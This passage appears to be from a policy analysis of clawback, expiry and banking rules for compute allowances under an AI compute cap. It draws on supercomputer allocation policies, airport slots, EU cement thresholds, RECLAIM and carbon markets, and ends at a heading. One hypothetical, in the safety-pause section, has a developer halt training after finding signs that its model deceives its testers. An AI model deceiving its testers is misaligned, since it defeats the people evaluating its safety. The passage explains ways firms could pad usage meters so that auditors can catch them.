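The US Department of Energy (DOE) gives researchers time on its largest machines through several programmes. One is the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), whose year runs from July to June. The DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information* lists the cuts for the 2026 year:

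| Checkpoint | Share of allocation used | Cut in the unused balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2026 | Under 10% | 25% |
| 1 November 2026 | 10% to 25% | 15% |
| 1 March 2027 | Under 25% | 50% |
| 1 March 2027 | 25% to 50% | 25% |

A project working at an even pace would use a third of its hours by November and two-thirds by March, so only projects well behind that pace lose any hours.

An authority writing a clawback for compute allowances would likewise need a meter (for ALCC, the hours charged to a project), a use test (those hours as a share of the allocation), thresholds, checkpoints and a size of cut. It would also have to decide how much notice to give, which excuses to accept and who hears appeals. ALCC project leaders get an email two weeks before each cut and can request an exemption until one week before it, so they have only about a week to make their case. The department reviews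 requests one by one, and its notice includes no list of acceptable reasons and no way to appeal. Under the rule for the 2024 programme year, the DOE Office of Science sent its first reminder on 1 December and checked use only once, on 15 January 2025. Projects that start slowly now face their first cut more than two months earlier in the programme year, with less warning.

Other centres set these terms differently. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), near Chicago, publishes only maximum cuts for projects in INCITE, a sister programme that follows the calendar year. Under ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, a project that has used less than 10 per cent of its allocation by 1 May can lose up to 30 per cent of its unused balance, and one still below 10 per cent on 1 September can lose up to 75 per cent. Staff decide the actual cut in discussion with the project's leaders. This discretion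 makes it harder for a project to calculate how much padding it needs, but it also gives persuasive leaders more to gain by arguing.

The Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory (EMSL) in Washington State removes unused time in blocks instead of using percentage bands. According to EMSL's *Lack of Use*, it usually does this every quarter for large allocations and every half-year for small ones. It never reduces a project's balance below what would remain if the project had used its time at an even pace. EMSL calls this expiry, but it is a clawback, because a project that keeps pace loses nothing.

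The LUMI supercomputer in Finland follows a policy of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body. Under LUMI's *Resource cut-off policy* (2026), a project that has used no more than 40 per cent of its allocation after six months has its "resources" cut to 60 per cent of the total, with at least a month's notice. "Resources" could mean either the unused part of the allocation or the whole allocation. If it means the unused part, a project that has used 39 per cent loses one percentage point. If it means the whole allocation, that project has only 21 per cent of its original allocation left, while a project that has used 41 per cent still has 59.

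### The cliff at 10 per cent

Suppose the ALCC rule applies to Firm B, which has 300 units and has used 24 of them by the November checkpoint. That is 8 per cent, so B loses a quarter of its remaining 276 units, or 69, and keeps 207.

Suppose that in late October B runs enough pointless jobs to use slightly more than 6 extra units. It passes 10 per cent, loses only 15 per cent of its remaining 270 units, or about 40, and keeps about 229. By wasting 6 units, B ends up with 22 more than if it had wasted none. Firm D, which needed 70 units on top of the new-entrant reserve, could have got almost all of them from the 69 that B would otherwise have lost, but with only 40 available it is 30 short.

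The rule has a cliff, a point where a tiny change in use causes a large change in the cut. The jump equals the difference between the two cut rates multiplied by the unused balance, here 0.10 × 270 = 27 units. Each wasted unit reduces what B keeps by only three-quarters of a unit, because B would have lost the other quarter anyway. The jump is so large that even a firm that had used nothing would gain by wasting 30 units, since it would keep 229 units instead of 225.

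B will use only 60 units this year. If it has no plans for the rest, the cut does not harm it and it has no reason to pad its usage with pointless jobs. Firms gain from padding if they can sell unused units, save them or keep them from a rival. These firms include the hoarders that a clawback should catch. Under a cap meant to limit risk, a firm may instead use up its units by bringing forward a real training run, which the cap was meant to slow.

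If B uses nothing more after November, in March it loses half of its remaining 207 units, bringing its losses over the two checkpoints to about 172 of its original 300. To escape the 50 per cent band, B must use more than 25 per cent, but the department's notice doesn't specify whether that means 25 per cent of the original allocation (75 units) or of the reduced one (about 58). A scheme with billions of dollars at stake would need to specify which applies.

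### Sliding scales

NERSC, the department's computing centre in Berkeley, has tried both steps and a sliding scale. Verdier (2005), in *redistribution of underutilzed allocations June 7*, announced cuts of 50 per cent of the unused balance for projects below 10 per cent and 25 per cent for those below 25 per cent. Bagwell (2021), in *AY 2021 First Allocation reductions completed*, reported smaller steps, with a top rate of 20 per cent for projects at or below 5 per cent. By 2024 NERSC had replaced the steps with a formula, which NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* explains with examples:

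cut = 0.5 × (planned use − actual use)

Each project states its planned use in its application. For example, a project might have 1,000 node-hours, where a node-hour is one node (a computer within the machine) running for one hour. If it planned to use 250 node-hours in the first quarter but used 50, it loses 100, which is half of the 200 it left unused.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado also measures projects against their own plans, but makes cuts in steps. NLR's *Resource Allocation Reductions* sets five bands, which range from no cut for a project that has used over 70 per cent of its planned time to date to a cut of 80 per cent of the planned amount for one that has used less than 20 per cent.

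The table applies each rule to B at its first checkpoint. The NLR, EMSL and NERSC rows assume that B planned to use 75 units a quarter. The ALCF row assumes the maximum cut.

| Rule | Kept if B has used 24 | Kept if B has used just over 30 | Effect of the extra 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCF, INCITE projects | 193.2 | 229.5 | +36.3 |
| ALCC, November | 207.0 | 229.5 | +22.5 |
| NLR | 234.8 | 243.8 | +9.0 |
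| EMSL | 225.0 | 225.0 | 0 |
| NERSC, 2024 | 250.5 | 247.5 | −3.0 |

When allowances are removed in steps, B gains by wasting units if it is close enough to the next step. On a sliding scale that removes a share s of the shortfall, each wasted unit saves s units from removal but uses up one, leaving B 1 − s units worse off. With s at 0.5, as at NERSC, wasting 6 units leaves B 3 units worse off. EMSL in effect sets s at 1, so B is left with 225 units whether it has used 24 or 75, and gains nothing by padding its usage or by economising.

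A scale that does not reward waste at one checkpoint can still reward it over several. NERSC's formula for 2024 applied three times, each time to the total shortfall since January, and as published it gave no credit for hours already removed. If B used 24 units in the first quarter and 12 in each of the next two, it would lose 25.5, then 57, then 88.5. Wasting 6 more units in the first quarter would reduce each loss by 3, saving 9 in total and leaving B with a net gain of 3 units in October. NLR avoids this by subtracting what it has already taken from each quarter's reduction.

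Measuring holders against their own plans also gives them a reason to misstate those plans. NLR gives the example of two projects with 100,000 units each and identical use over the year. The project that planned an even 25,000 a quarter loses over 13,000 units after a slow first quarter. The other planned only 10,000 for that quarter, used 9,000 and loses nothing. NLR regards this as a reward for accurate planning, which it is for honest users. But a firm that wanted to keep its allowance without using it could put most of its planned use in the last quarter, when it is too late for anyone else to use what it gives up. Under the current version of NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*, staff step in if plans across the whole centre put too much use in one quarter, which partly addresses the problem.

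The checkpoint also can't come too early. Near the end of the first quarter of 2024, NERSC (2024) told project leaders that more than half of all projects had used less than 8 per cent of their time, and more than a fifth had used none. Most of these were probably slow starters, and some recovered. The share of projects on pace to use at least 90 per cent of their GPU time rose from 27 per cent in April to about 40 per cent in October. Yet 7 per cent of projects had already used nine-tenths of theirs by April, so a checkpoint in autumn would have left them short for months.

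### Airport slots

A slot is permission to take off or land at a set time at a crowded airport. Airlines hold slots in series, such as one every Sunday morning through the summer. The European Commission explains that under the EU's Slot Regulation, an airline must use at least 80 per cent of a series or lose its claim to the same series the following year.

This cliff is much higher than ALCC's. In a 31-week season, an airline needs 25 flights to pass. If it has made 24 with a week to go, one more flight secures all 31 slots for next summer, even if the plane is almost empty. The fear is that airlines will operate "ghost flights" only to keep their slots.

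In December 2021, Lufthansa blamed the European Commission for forcing it to operate 18,000 flights that winter at its Lufthansa and Brussels Airlines brands purely to keep slots. *Airlines square off with the EU and one another over 'ghost flight'* (Hetzner, 2022) reports the dispute, in which every party had a commercial or institutional stake. The Commission had already lowered the threshold to 50 per cent, and air traffic in early January stood at 77 per cent of its 2019 level, so officials doubted that the rule was the problem. Ryanair, which wanted more slots at big airports, told Lufthansa to sell the seats cheaply. Airports, which earn money from passing passengers, dismissed talk of ghost flights as a doomsday scenario.

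The larger figures are no more reliable. According to National Geographic's *More than 10,000 'ghost flights' flew over European skies in winter 2021/22*, Greenpeace extrapolated its estimate for all European carriers from Lufthansa's figure. A Lufthansa spokesperson also told the magazine that the flights were scheduled and poorly booked, which is different from being empty.

British data suggest that the slot rule was not the main cause of these flights. Mother Jones' *Almost 15,000 "Ghost Flights" Have Left the UK Since Pandemic Began* reports 14,472 near-empty departures while the government had suspended the rule completely. After the rule returned at 50 per cent in October 2021, the monthly number didn't change, according to Fortune (2022). If airlines had been flying empty planes mainly to keep slots, the number should have been low during the suspension and risen afterwards. Cargo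 explains few of the flights, since the National Observer found official records of fewer than 300 that carried cargo but no passengers. The rule does give airlines a reason to fly empty planes, but nobody in this dispute measured its effect. These figures are also weak evidence of how many flights an 80 per cent threshold would produce in a slump, because a 50 per cent threshold is easy to meet once traffic has partly recovered.

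Regulators took the danger seriously enough to suspend or relax the rule repeatedly. *'Ghost flights'* (Soone, 2022) lists EU suspensions in 2002, 2003 and 2009, then a complete waiver from March 2020. For summer 2021 the Commission proposed a threshold of 40 per cent, and the Council and Parliament settled on 50. The Commission kept it at 50 for the winter and raised it to 64 for summer 2022. The airlines' trade association, IATA, lobbied for a low threshold and claimed that many EU governments supported 30 per cent.

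Waivers can also outlast the emergency. In the United States, the ordinary 80 per cent rule applied at New York's airports for less than seven months between March 2020 and late 2026, according to dates in *FAA Lets Airlines Keep New York Airport Slots Without Flying*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing. The pandemic waiver ended in October 2022. In May 2023 regulators began another because of a shortage of air traffic controllers, and they have since extended it to October 2027. Under it, airlines may return up to 10 per cent of their slots at JFK and LaGuardia and still have them count as used, but no other airline may use the returned capacity.

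### Cement plants at half output

The European cement industry offers a much better measurement of the same fault. From 2013, the EU tied each plant's free carbon allowances to its output the previous year. A plant that made at least half of its historical output kept its full grant. Below half it received 50 per cent of it, below a quarter 25 per cent, and below a tenth nothing. The EU wanted to stop giving full grants to plants that were barely running, which is also the purpose of a clawback.

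Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds*, describe a plant with a historical output of a million tonnes of clinker, the baked material that mills grind into cement. If demand would keep the plant at 40 per cent of that output, raising production to 50 per cent doubles its free allowances, a gain of €2.9 million at a carbon price of €8 a tonne. The extra emissions cost €0.64 million. The plant therefore profits as long as it loses less than about €2.3 million on the extra clinker, for which there is no local demand.

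The study covers 246 plants in 2012, the first year whose output counted. Individual plants' output is secret, so Branger and colleagues inferred it from public emissions records, since clinker plants emit a fairly steady amount per tonne. They then estimated what each plant would have made without the thresholds, using a statistical model relating past output to cement demand, national income and the plant's size, efficiency and distance from the coast. They ran 10,000 simulations to show the uncertainty.

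Plants made an estimated 6.4 million tonnes of excess clinker (95 per cent range 2.3 to 10.2 million), about 5 per cent of EU output, and emitted an estimated 5.8 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide. The excess was concentrated where demand had collapsed. Output was 28 per cent above the estimated level in Spain and 56 per cent above it in Greece. In the low-demand countries, plants bunched just above 25 and 50 per cent of historical output, which they had not done in 2011. The thresholds should have cut the grants of 50 plants there, but only 20 lost anything.

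| Allocation rule | Free allowances to the cement sector (millions) |
|---|---|
| No thresholds | 144.5 |
| Thresholds, if no plant had raised its output | 123.2 |
| Thresholds, with the output plants chose | 138.1 |
| Grant proportional to last year's output | 98.2 |

Plants undid about 70 per cent of the saving the thresholds should have made by raising their output. In the published version of their paper, Branger and colleagues (2015) estimate that the thresholds cut free allowances by 4 per cent, compared with 32 per cent under a proportional rule.

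The estimates depend on what the plants would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe. Branger and colleagues also assume that cement prices and sales would have been the same under every rule. They support this with interviews in which executives said they did not pass carbon costs on to customers, but warn that the assumption might fail at a higher carbon price. However, the executives also confirmed that they raised output to reach thresholds, and the bunching is hard to explain any other way. The case for the proportional rule is weaker. The rule removes the cliff, but as a form of updating it subsidises every extra tonne of output, and the assumption of unchanged sales leaves that effect out.

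The companies did this in three ways. Some exported the surplus, and net clinker exports from the low-demand countries rose from 1.9 to 6.2 million tonnes in a year. Others put more clinker into their cement. Companies with several plants also moved production between them. One Portuguese company raised output at one plant from about 34 to 64 per cent of its historical level while output at its other two fell, and all three finished above half. A company with separate allowances for several data centres could do the same by moving jobs over a network, which is far cheaper than moving clinker by lorry. An authority should therefore test total use across the company and its subsidiaries, not use at each site.

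### What a meter could show

Supercomputing centres can use simple meters because nobody makes much money by cheating them. The Czech national centre charges for nodes from the moment its scheduler assigns them, whether or not they do any calculation, according to IT4Innovations' *Resource Accounting Policy*. This is a reasonable way to bill, since nobody else can use a reserved node, but it would be almost worthless as a use test for a company with its own chips. B could pass by reserving idle chips for an internal project, without running any jobs. An auditor could compare the reservations with electricity records and check whether a customer that rents chips and never uses them is really a sister company.

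Counting the hours in which chips are busy can overstate how much of an allowance is really used. The standard utilisation reading on an Nvidia chip shows the share of time in which at least one program was running, even if it occupied a tiny part of the chip, so a trivial loop can read as 100 per cent. Auditors can detect this by also checking power use, because an H100 draws up to about 700 watts at full load and much less when nearly idle. If utilisation is full but power is low, the user is either padding its usage or running very inefficient software.

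FLOP performed is the closest match for a cap that limits computation, but it is the hardest to measure. An auditor can estimate a large language model's training computation at about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, then compare the estimate with the company's logs and power use. To inflate the total, a company has to do real arithmetic, but the arithmetic need not be useful. It could multiply random numbers, answer easy questions with an oversized model or train a model that it intends to delete. The auditor could ask for saved copies of the model from two points in the training run, repeat the training between them and check whether the results match. A match would show that the training took place, but not that anyone wanted the model.

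Padding with real arithmetic uses electricity, but the electricity costs too little to deter padding at a cliff. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a fully loaded H100 uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour. If one unit of allowance is a million chip-hours, B could use its 6 units on chips it already owns for about $420,000, plus the cost of cooling, and keep 22 million chip-hours of allowance it would otherwise lose.

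The audit's error may also be as large as the amounts at issue. Dean and Larsen hope to keep the error in their proposed workload logs to about 6 per cent. If B's chips could use 300 units in a full year, they could use 100 by November. A 6 per cent error would then be 6 units, about what B needs to pass the threshold. On a sliding scale like NERSC's, the same error would change the cut by only 3 units at a single checkpoint.

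The authority can discourage exaggeration at no extra cost by using a single audited figure for both the cap and the use test. A firm has reason to understate its use when it is close to its cap and to overstate it when it faces a clawback. With a single figure, any exaggeration made to pass the use test also counts against the cap. This restrains a firm near its limit but not B, which is so far below its allowance that it can exaggerate freely.

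The amount of computing time a team uses doesn't show whether it was efficient or idle. In an email to a Jefferson Lab (2025) mailing list, a physicist reported that colleagues had tuned their software early in the year and had since used only 86,000 of their 200,000 node-hours at NERSC. For the next year they received 50,000, much less than they had asked for. The physicist assumed that their low use was part of the reason. That is one user's guess about a single award, but any clawback based only on the amount used would also take time away from a team like this.

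### Safety pauses and other excuses

A developer with 300 units might normally use 25 a month. If in August it finds signs that its new model deceives its testers and halts training for three months, it will have used only 25 units, or 8 per cent, by November. Under the ALCC rule it would then lose about 69 units, as many as B. Using slightly more than 5 extra units would reduce the loss to about 40, but this would mean training the model it has just judged unsafe for about six more days.

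Safety testing during training creates a milder version of the problem. Testing a model takes far less computation than training it, and much of the work is people reading the results and deciding what to repair. A firm that spends a month on this before each new stage of training will show slower compute use than one that skips it, so the rule needs a clause excusing allowances left unused because of safety testing.

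Aviation has an exemption called justified non-use, but it would not cover a voluntary pause. It applies to events such as the closure of an airport or a serious disturbance of its operations. When war in the Middle East threatened jet fuel supplies in 2026, the European Commission confirmed that airlines could be excused for supply problems at airports but not for high fuel prices, ch-aviation reports. ACI Europe's *Airports welcome EC guidance aimed at alleviating oil crisis on aviation sector* (2026) adds that airlines must seek the exemption case by case and that the cancellation must result directly from the shortage. All of these grounds lie outside the airline's control. A late grid connection would fit that model well enough, but a developer that pauses training for safety does so by choice, so a compute scheme would have to name safety pauses as a separate ground.

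The procedure for claiming justified non-use matters as much as the grounds for it. Lufthansa complained to Hetzner that such claims took too long and required approval at both ends of a route. If a developer had to wait weeks for a decision, it might meanwhile continue a training run it had doubts about. It would be safer to protect the allowance automatically from the day the developer declares a pause and examine the evidence afterwards. The developer could lodge the test results that alarmed it, along with a sealed copy of the model. Meter readings would show whether its chips were idle or being used for another training run. If the authority measures use against plans, it could remove the paused weeks from the plan, so the developer in the example would have used 25 units against a plan of 25.

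This still leaves the hoarder that calls its hoarding a safety pause. Airport regulators have made that less attractive by letting holders give up their units for a season while keeping their claim to the next one. B1 TV's *Companiile aeriene din Marea Britanie pot anula zboruri*, relaying Reuters, reported that the British government allowed this in 2026 to prevent disruption from a fuel shortage and to spare airlines the pressure to run almost empty planes. A developer that has really paused loses little by returning its units for the months it expects to be idle. But a hoarder that returns its units can no longer use them to keep D out, provided the authority may reissue them.

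Airlines made little use of the British offer, which let them return up to 5 per cent of their slots in each of two rounds. Of 970,278 slots at nine airports, they returned 0.54 per cent in the first round and 0.24 per cent in the second, according to *Utilisation of the UK Governments alleviation related to fuel Situation (NS26)* (2026) by ACL, the body that allocates the slots. At Heathrow, Qatar Airways returned nothing in the first round and 176 of the 177 slots it was allowed to return in the second. Ryanair returned none of its nearly 29,000 slots at Manchester in either round. These figures are some evidence that holders don't rush to exploit a generous excuse. But the normal rule already lets an airline skip a fifth of its flights, and an airline with full planes has no reason to cancel them.

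Holders should be able to appeal when the authority rejects their excuse for not using units, and the authority must decide what to do with those units in the meantime. If it reissues them immediately, it can't restore them after a successful appeal unless it has kept a few units in reserve. Freezing them until the appeal ends lets a hoarder keep them from anyone else for months just by filing an appeal. NERSC removes the time first and lets the project request more later if it needs it. That works on a shared machine, where program managers usually have some hours in reserve. Under a cap with no spare units, the authority would need either to set aside its own reserve or to set a deadline for deciding appeals within weeks.

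## Expiry dates and saving for later years

Judging whether a holder has used its allowance requires meters and a way to handle excuses and appeals. An authority can avoid most of that judging by issuing dated allowances, which are valid only for a fixed period, such as the calendar year 2028.

Many schemes let holders use allowances outside the period they were issued for. Banking lets a holder save unused allowances for a later period, and borrowing lets it use a later period's allowances early. An authority that permits banking can limit the bank, which is the total that holders have saved. It can also discount saved units, so that a unit carried into next year covers less than one unit of use.

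All of this applies mainly to flow allowances, since a firm with unused room under a stock allowance simply keeps that room.

### How saving links one year's price to the next

Suppose allowances for this year cost $20, everyone expects next year's to cost $60, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If holders can save, buying now and selling next year is very profitable. The extra buying raises this year's price, and the saved units lower next year's. Savers stop when the gap only just pays them interest, perhaps at $36 and $40. As long as someone is saving, then,

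p₂ = (1 + r) × p₁

where p₁ is today's price, p₂ is the price people expect next year and r is the interest rate. Saving moves units only forwards in time, so it gives no relief when this year is the scarce one. Borrowing does, because it brings next year's units into this year.

Suppose holders can do neither and the period has a few weeks left. By then firms can hardly change how many allowances they need. If they hold slightly more than they need in total, the spare ones will soon be worthless, so sellers undercut one another and the price falls towards zero. If they hold slightly fewer, firms that are still short will pay anything up to the penalty. Earlier in the period, the price is roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance of a shortage. With a $100 penalty and a 30 per cent chance, an allowance trades near $30. If an audit then lowers the chance to 5 per cent, the price falls to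 about $5.

### Europe's first phase

The price of allowances in the EU carbon market fell almost to zero in this way. From 2005 to 2007, firms could save allowances for later years within the period. They could also in effect borrow, because they received each year's allowances in February and handed in the previous year's in April. But they could carry nothing into 2008. Once the figures of April 2006 had revealed a small surplus, the price depended on whether firms would use it up by the end of 2007. They did not, and a surplus of about 3 per cent reduced the price of a first-phase allowance to a few cents. At the same time, an allowance valid from 2008 cost more than €20, although it also covered one tonne of carbon dioxide.

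Governments imposed the ban because the second phase coincided with their national targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. They would have had to cover any carried-over allowances with national ones. The ban also kept the first phase's excess allowances out of the second. A compute authority is likely to make its worst mistakes in its first grants too, since it will have no audited records to base them on. That is a good reason to keep the opening period short and let all its allowances lapse, even if their price falls to zero.

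### RECLAIM and the price surge of 2000

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) in Los Angeles had the opposite problem. It opened in 1994, and its main market covered more than 350 facilities that emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. The regional air regulator gave each facility a series of free yearly credits based on its past activity, and the yearly amounts shrank until 2003. According to South Coast AQMD's *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001), each credit covered one pound of emissions in one compliance year and expired at the end of that year.

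The regulator foresaw that a single expiry date would make prices swing. It therefore assigned facilities at random to two cycles, one running from January to December and the other from July to June, and let each facility use credits from either. A facility on the calendar-year cycle could cover emissions from the first half of 2000 with credits that expired that June. According to Wyman's *RECLAIM*, this overlap was the only form of banking in the scheme.

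For years the credits were so cheap that few firms bought pollution controls. A ton's worth of credits for the current year cost $26 in 1994, $451 in 1998 and $1,827 in 1999. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002), based largely on interviews, found that allocations in the early years were 40 to 60 per cent above actual emissions. Allocations kept falling, and reached the level of actual emissions in about 1999.

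The following summer, drought cut California's usual hydropower imports from the Northwest, and power companies restarted old boilers without emission controls. They held about 14 per cent of the allocations for 2000 but bought 67 per cent of the December-expiring credits that were sold for cash. Under the state's newly deregulated electricity market they could pass the cost to customers, so the price of credits hardly restrained them. Credits for 2000 had sold for an average of $4,284 a ton in 1999. In the first ten months of 2000 they averaged about $39,000 a ton according to the covering letter of South Coast AQMD's report, or over $45,000 according to the attached paper. Several facilities shut down for a time because they earned more by selling credits than by operating. In May 2001 the regulator took the power producers out of the market and charged them $7.50 a pound ($15,000 a ton)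 for emissions above their allocations.

The ban on saving was one of several causes. Others identified in *California RECLAIM's market failure* were the energy shortage, manipulation by brokers, and design flaws that the regulator could have foreseen. But letting facilities save credits would have softened the surge. The figures in South Coast AQMD's report imply that facilities received about 41,400 tons of credits for 1994 and emitted 25,300. The 16,100 tons they left unused exceeded their whole initial allocation for 2003, which was 12,400 tons.

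That comparison also shows why EPA thought banking would have been a mistake. Firms would have used their banked credits and delayed installing controls even longer, and the agency feared a "fatal failure" of the programme at the expense of cleaner air. It recommended that firms instead save money or buy credits for future years in advance. A firm that bought its credits for 2000 in 1999 did escape the surge. But advance purchases only change who holds the credits for 2000 without adding any, so another firm is left short.

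RECLAIM's early prices were misleading because each credit was valid only for a set period. The price of 1994 credits, $26 a ton, didn't reflect expectations about 2000 because nobody could save them until then. If holders could have saved credits, the expected shortage would have raised the early price and made pollution controls worth buying sooner. Whether that benefit would have outweighed the harm from the saved credits depends on how generous the first grants were, and RECLAIM's were very generous.

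### The Kyoto surplus

Countries with targets under the Kyoto Protocol could save national allowances without limit. By the end of the first period, 2008 to 2012, they had a surplus of over 13 billion tonnes, according to Kollmuss (2013) in *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained*, a briefing for the campaign group Carbon Market Watch. Russia held 5.8 billion, Ukraine 2.6 billion and Poland 0.8 billion. Most of the surplus came from the choice of 1990 as the base year. Industry in the former Eastern bloc collapsed soon afterwards, so these countries received allowances for emissions that had stopped before the targets were negotiated. Kollmuss calculated that using the whole surplus would have let countries with targets do nothing more until well after 2020.

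At the UN climate talks in Doha in December 2012, countries agreed to a compromise that let them carry over their whole surplus but restricted its use (UNFCCC, *Report of the Conference of the Parties*, 2013). Each country had to put its saved allowances in a separate reserve account, which it could draw on only if its emissions from 2013 to 2020 exceeded its new allocation. A country could buy other countries' saved allowances only up to 2 per cent of its own first-period allocation. Russia had refused a target for the second period, so it could not sell to countries that had one.

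An amendment to the treaty also prevented a new surplus by cancelling any part of a country's new allocation above eight times its average annual emissions in 2008 to 2010. In an example from Kollmuss, a country's target allows 1,200 tonnes a year, or 9,600 over the eight-year period, but it has recently emitted only 1,000 a year, so it keeps 8,000 allowances and loses 1,600. By the same calculation, Ukraine stood to lose about 2.5 billion allowances. Its government had a footnote added to the amendment that rejected any cancellation or limit on "this legitimately acquired sovereign property".

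Politics restricted the use of the old surplus at least as much as the formal limits did. Australia, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and two smaller states declared that they would not buy it, and EU law already ruled out its use. The amendment came into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed. The Doha texts also left open what would happen to any surplus after 2020. Most parties regarded the allowances only as a means of meeting treaty targets, but Ukraine's footnote treats them as property. If a compute treaty allowed saving, its drafters would need to settle whether saved allowances are property before anyone had savings to defend. The Diffusion Rule's flat country allocations would probably have created a similar surplus.

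### The Market Stability Reserve

The EU has let firms save carbon allowances since 2008, and after the recession they built up about 2 billion. Taking these back would have been legally and politically difficult. Since 2019 the EU has instead reduced the supply of new allowances through the Market Stability Reserve.

Once a year the Commission publishes the number of allowances in circulation. If there are more than 1,096 million, it withholds allowances equal to 24 per cent of that number from government auctions over the next twelve months and places them in the reserve. With 1.2 billion in circulation, for example, it would withhold 288 million. If there are between 833 million and 1,096 million, it withholds only the excess over 833 million, and if there are fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million from the reserve. Firms keep the allowances they have saved, but they have to run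 them down when fewer new ones are for sale.

Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled whatever the reserve holds above 400 million allowances. It has cancelled more than 3 billion, about one and a half times the scheme's total emissions in 2005. In April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop the cancellations and keep the surplus as a buffer (European Commission, *EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market*, 2026). Carbon Market Watch urged lawmakers to reject the plan, warning of another long glut and low prices (Carbon Pulse, *Axing MSR 'invalidation clause' risks new oversupply shock in EU carbon market*, 2026).

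The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026) reports that member states wanted to suspend cancellation until the end of 2030 and then resume it above 800 million. The Parliament preferred a threshold of 650 million from February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul*. The two sides settled on 700 million on 20 October. Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂* reports that the Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions. The Council had not yet formally adopted it, and the threshold stays at 400 million until it does.

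The size of the buffer is therefore a political choice that changes with energy prices. The lower threshold cancels surplus allowances that might ease a shortage after the mid-2030s, when the cap will be much tighter. The higher threshold leaves up to 300 million more allowances that a future government could release.

### Why a saved FLOP grows stronger

A FLOP saved for a later year produces more capability than one used now, because algorithms improve. Estimates vary widely on how fast the computation needed for a given capability falls. Carbon dioxide is different because a tonne does about the same damage whether a plant emits it this year or in two years' time.

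*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year. These figures mostly cover pretraining, the main stage of training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that improvements made after pretraining contribute a further factor of three, which would bring the total to about ninefold a year.

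Comparing individual models gives higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. The yearly reduction ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because it found so few cases.

The rate of progress may vary with model size and over time. Ho and colleagues put the total gain over about a decade at 22,000-fold, or 2.7 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates roughly 3,360-fold for large models and perhaps only 20-fold, or 1.35 times a year, for very small ones. Those small models use about 10¹⁶ FLOP, far too little for any cap to cover. But the paper also attributes 72 per cent of the gain for large models, measured on a logarithmic scale, to a single design change, the switch to the transformer, which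 today's language models are built on. If progress comes in jumps like this, a unit saved from just before a jump until just after it gains far more than it would at the average rate.

### Firm B saves its 240 units

Suppose the example with Firms A to D takes place in 2028 and the authority has no clawback. B has 240 units left and may save them. To offset efficiency gains, the authority cuts the cap to a third each year, from 1,000 units in 2028 to 333 in 2029 and 111 in 2030. B uses its whole grant in 2029 and carries the 240 saved units into 2030.

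B's 240 saved units are now more than twice the entire cap. If B and everyone else use all they have, the total for 2030 is 351 units instead of 111. B's grant has shrunk to 33, so with its savings it could carry out a training run of 273 units, about eight times as large as the authority intended for a firm of its size. B probably has enough hardware to do this. If the chips it owned in 2028 can perform 300 units a year, the run would take about eleven months.

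Discounting removes most of this. If each saved unit shrinks to a third of its size every year, as the cap does, B's 240 units become 80 in 2029 and about 27 in 2030. B can then use up to 138 units in 2030, still 24 per cent over that year's cap. At the assumed rate of progress, 27 units in 2030 can train the same model as 240 units in 2028, so B has only postponed training it could have done in 2028.

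The authority's estimate of progress may be wrong. The table converts each amount into the 2028 units that would have trained an equally capable model.

| True yearly gain in efficiency | B's 240 units in 2030, no discount | B's 27 units after the discount | The whole 2030 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 960 | 107 | 444 |
| 3 times | 2,160 | 240 | 1,000 |
| 6 times | 8,640 | 960 | 4,000 |
| 10 times | 24,000 | 2,667 | 11,111 |

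If the true rate is six, B's discounted savings are worth four times what they should be. The cap is also four times what it should be, which is a much bigger failure. The discounted savings equal 24 per cent of the cap in every row, so the authority can keep savings in proportion to the cap without knowing the true rate, provided it discounts both by the same factor. Holders lose out when progress is slow. At a rate of two, B gets back less than half the capability it gave up.

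Discounting also changes who wants to save. Without it, a firm that expects the price of a unit to triple in a year as the cap shrinks can expect a 200 per cent return from saving, against 10 per cent in a bank. Firms would then save even units they had good uses for, until they had moved so much computation into later years that the price rose by no more than the interest rate. This would undo much of the planned reduction in the cap. With a threefold discount, a unit worth $100 this year becomes a third of a $300 unit next year. The saver gets its $100 back without interest, so only firms with no worthwhile use for their units this year will save them.

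Firms can plan for a discount only if they know the rate in advance. A scheme for nitrogen oxides in the north-eastern United States discounted saved allowances once the total saved grew too large. *Hotspots in Emission Trading Programs* points out that the discount depended on how much all holders saved, so a firm learned the rate only after it had decided how much to save. A compute authority that revised its discount every January to follow the latest research would create the same uncertainty.

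The EU's method of withholding new allowances would be too weak here. Europe's cap falls by a few per cent a year, so its auctions remain large enough to offset a surplus over time. In 2030 the compute authority would have only 111 new units to withhold, and even if it withheld them all, B's 240 undiscounted units would exceed the cap.

Borrowing is harder to defend than saving under a cap meant to limit risk, because it brings forward computation that the cap is supposed to delay. A firm that has already used its 2029 and 2030 units also gains if the scheme collapses before it has to repay them, so it will probably lobby for that. Firms with savings want the scheme to survive, at least while they trust the authority to honour their saved units. Holders of US sulphur allowances lost that trust when their savings became almost worthless.

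### Short validity, discounting or a ceiling on use

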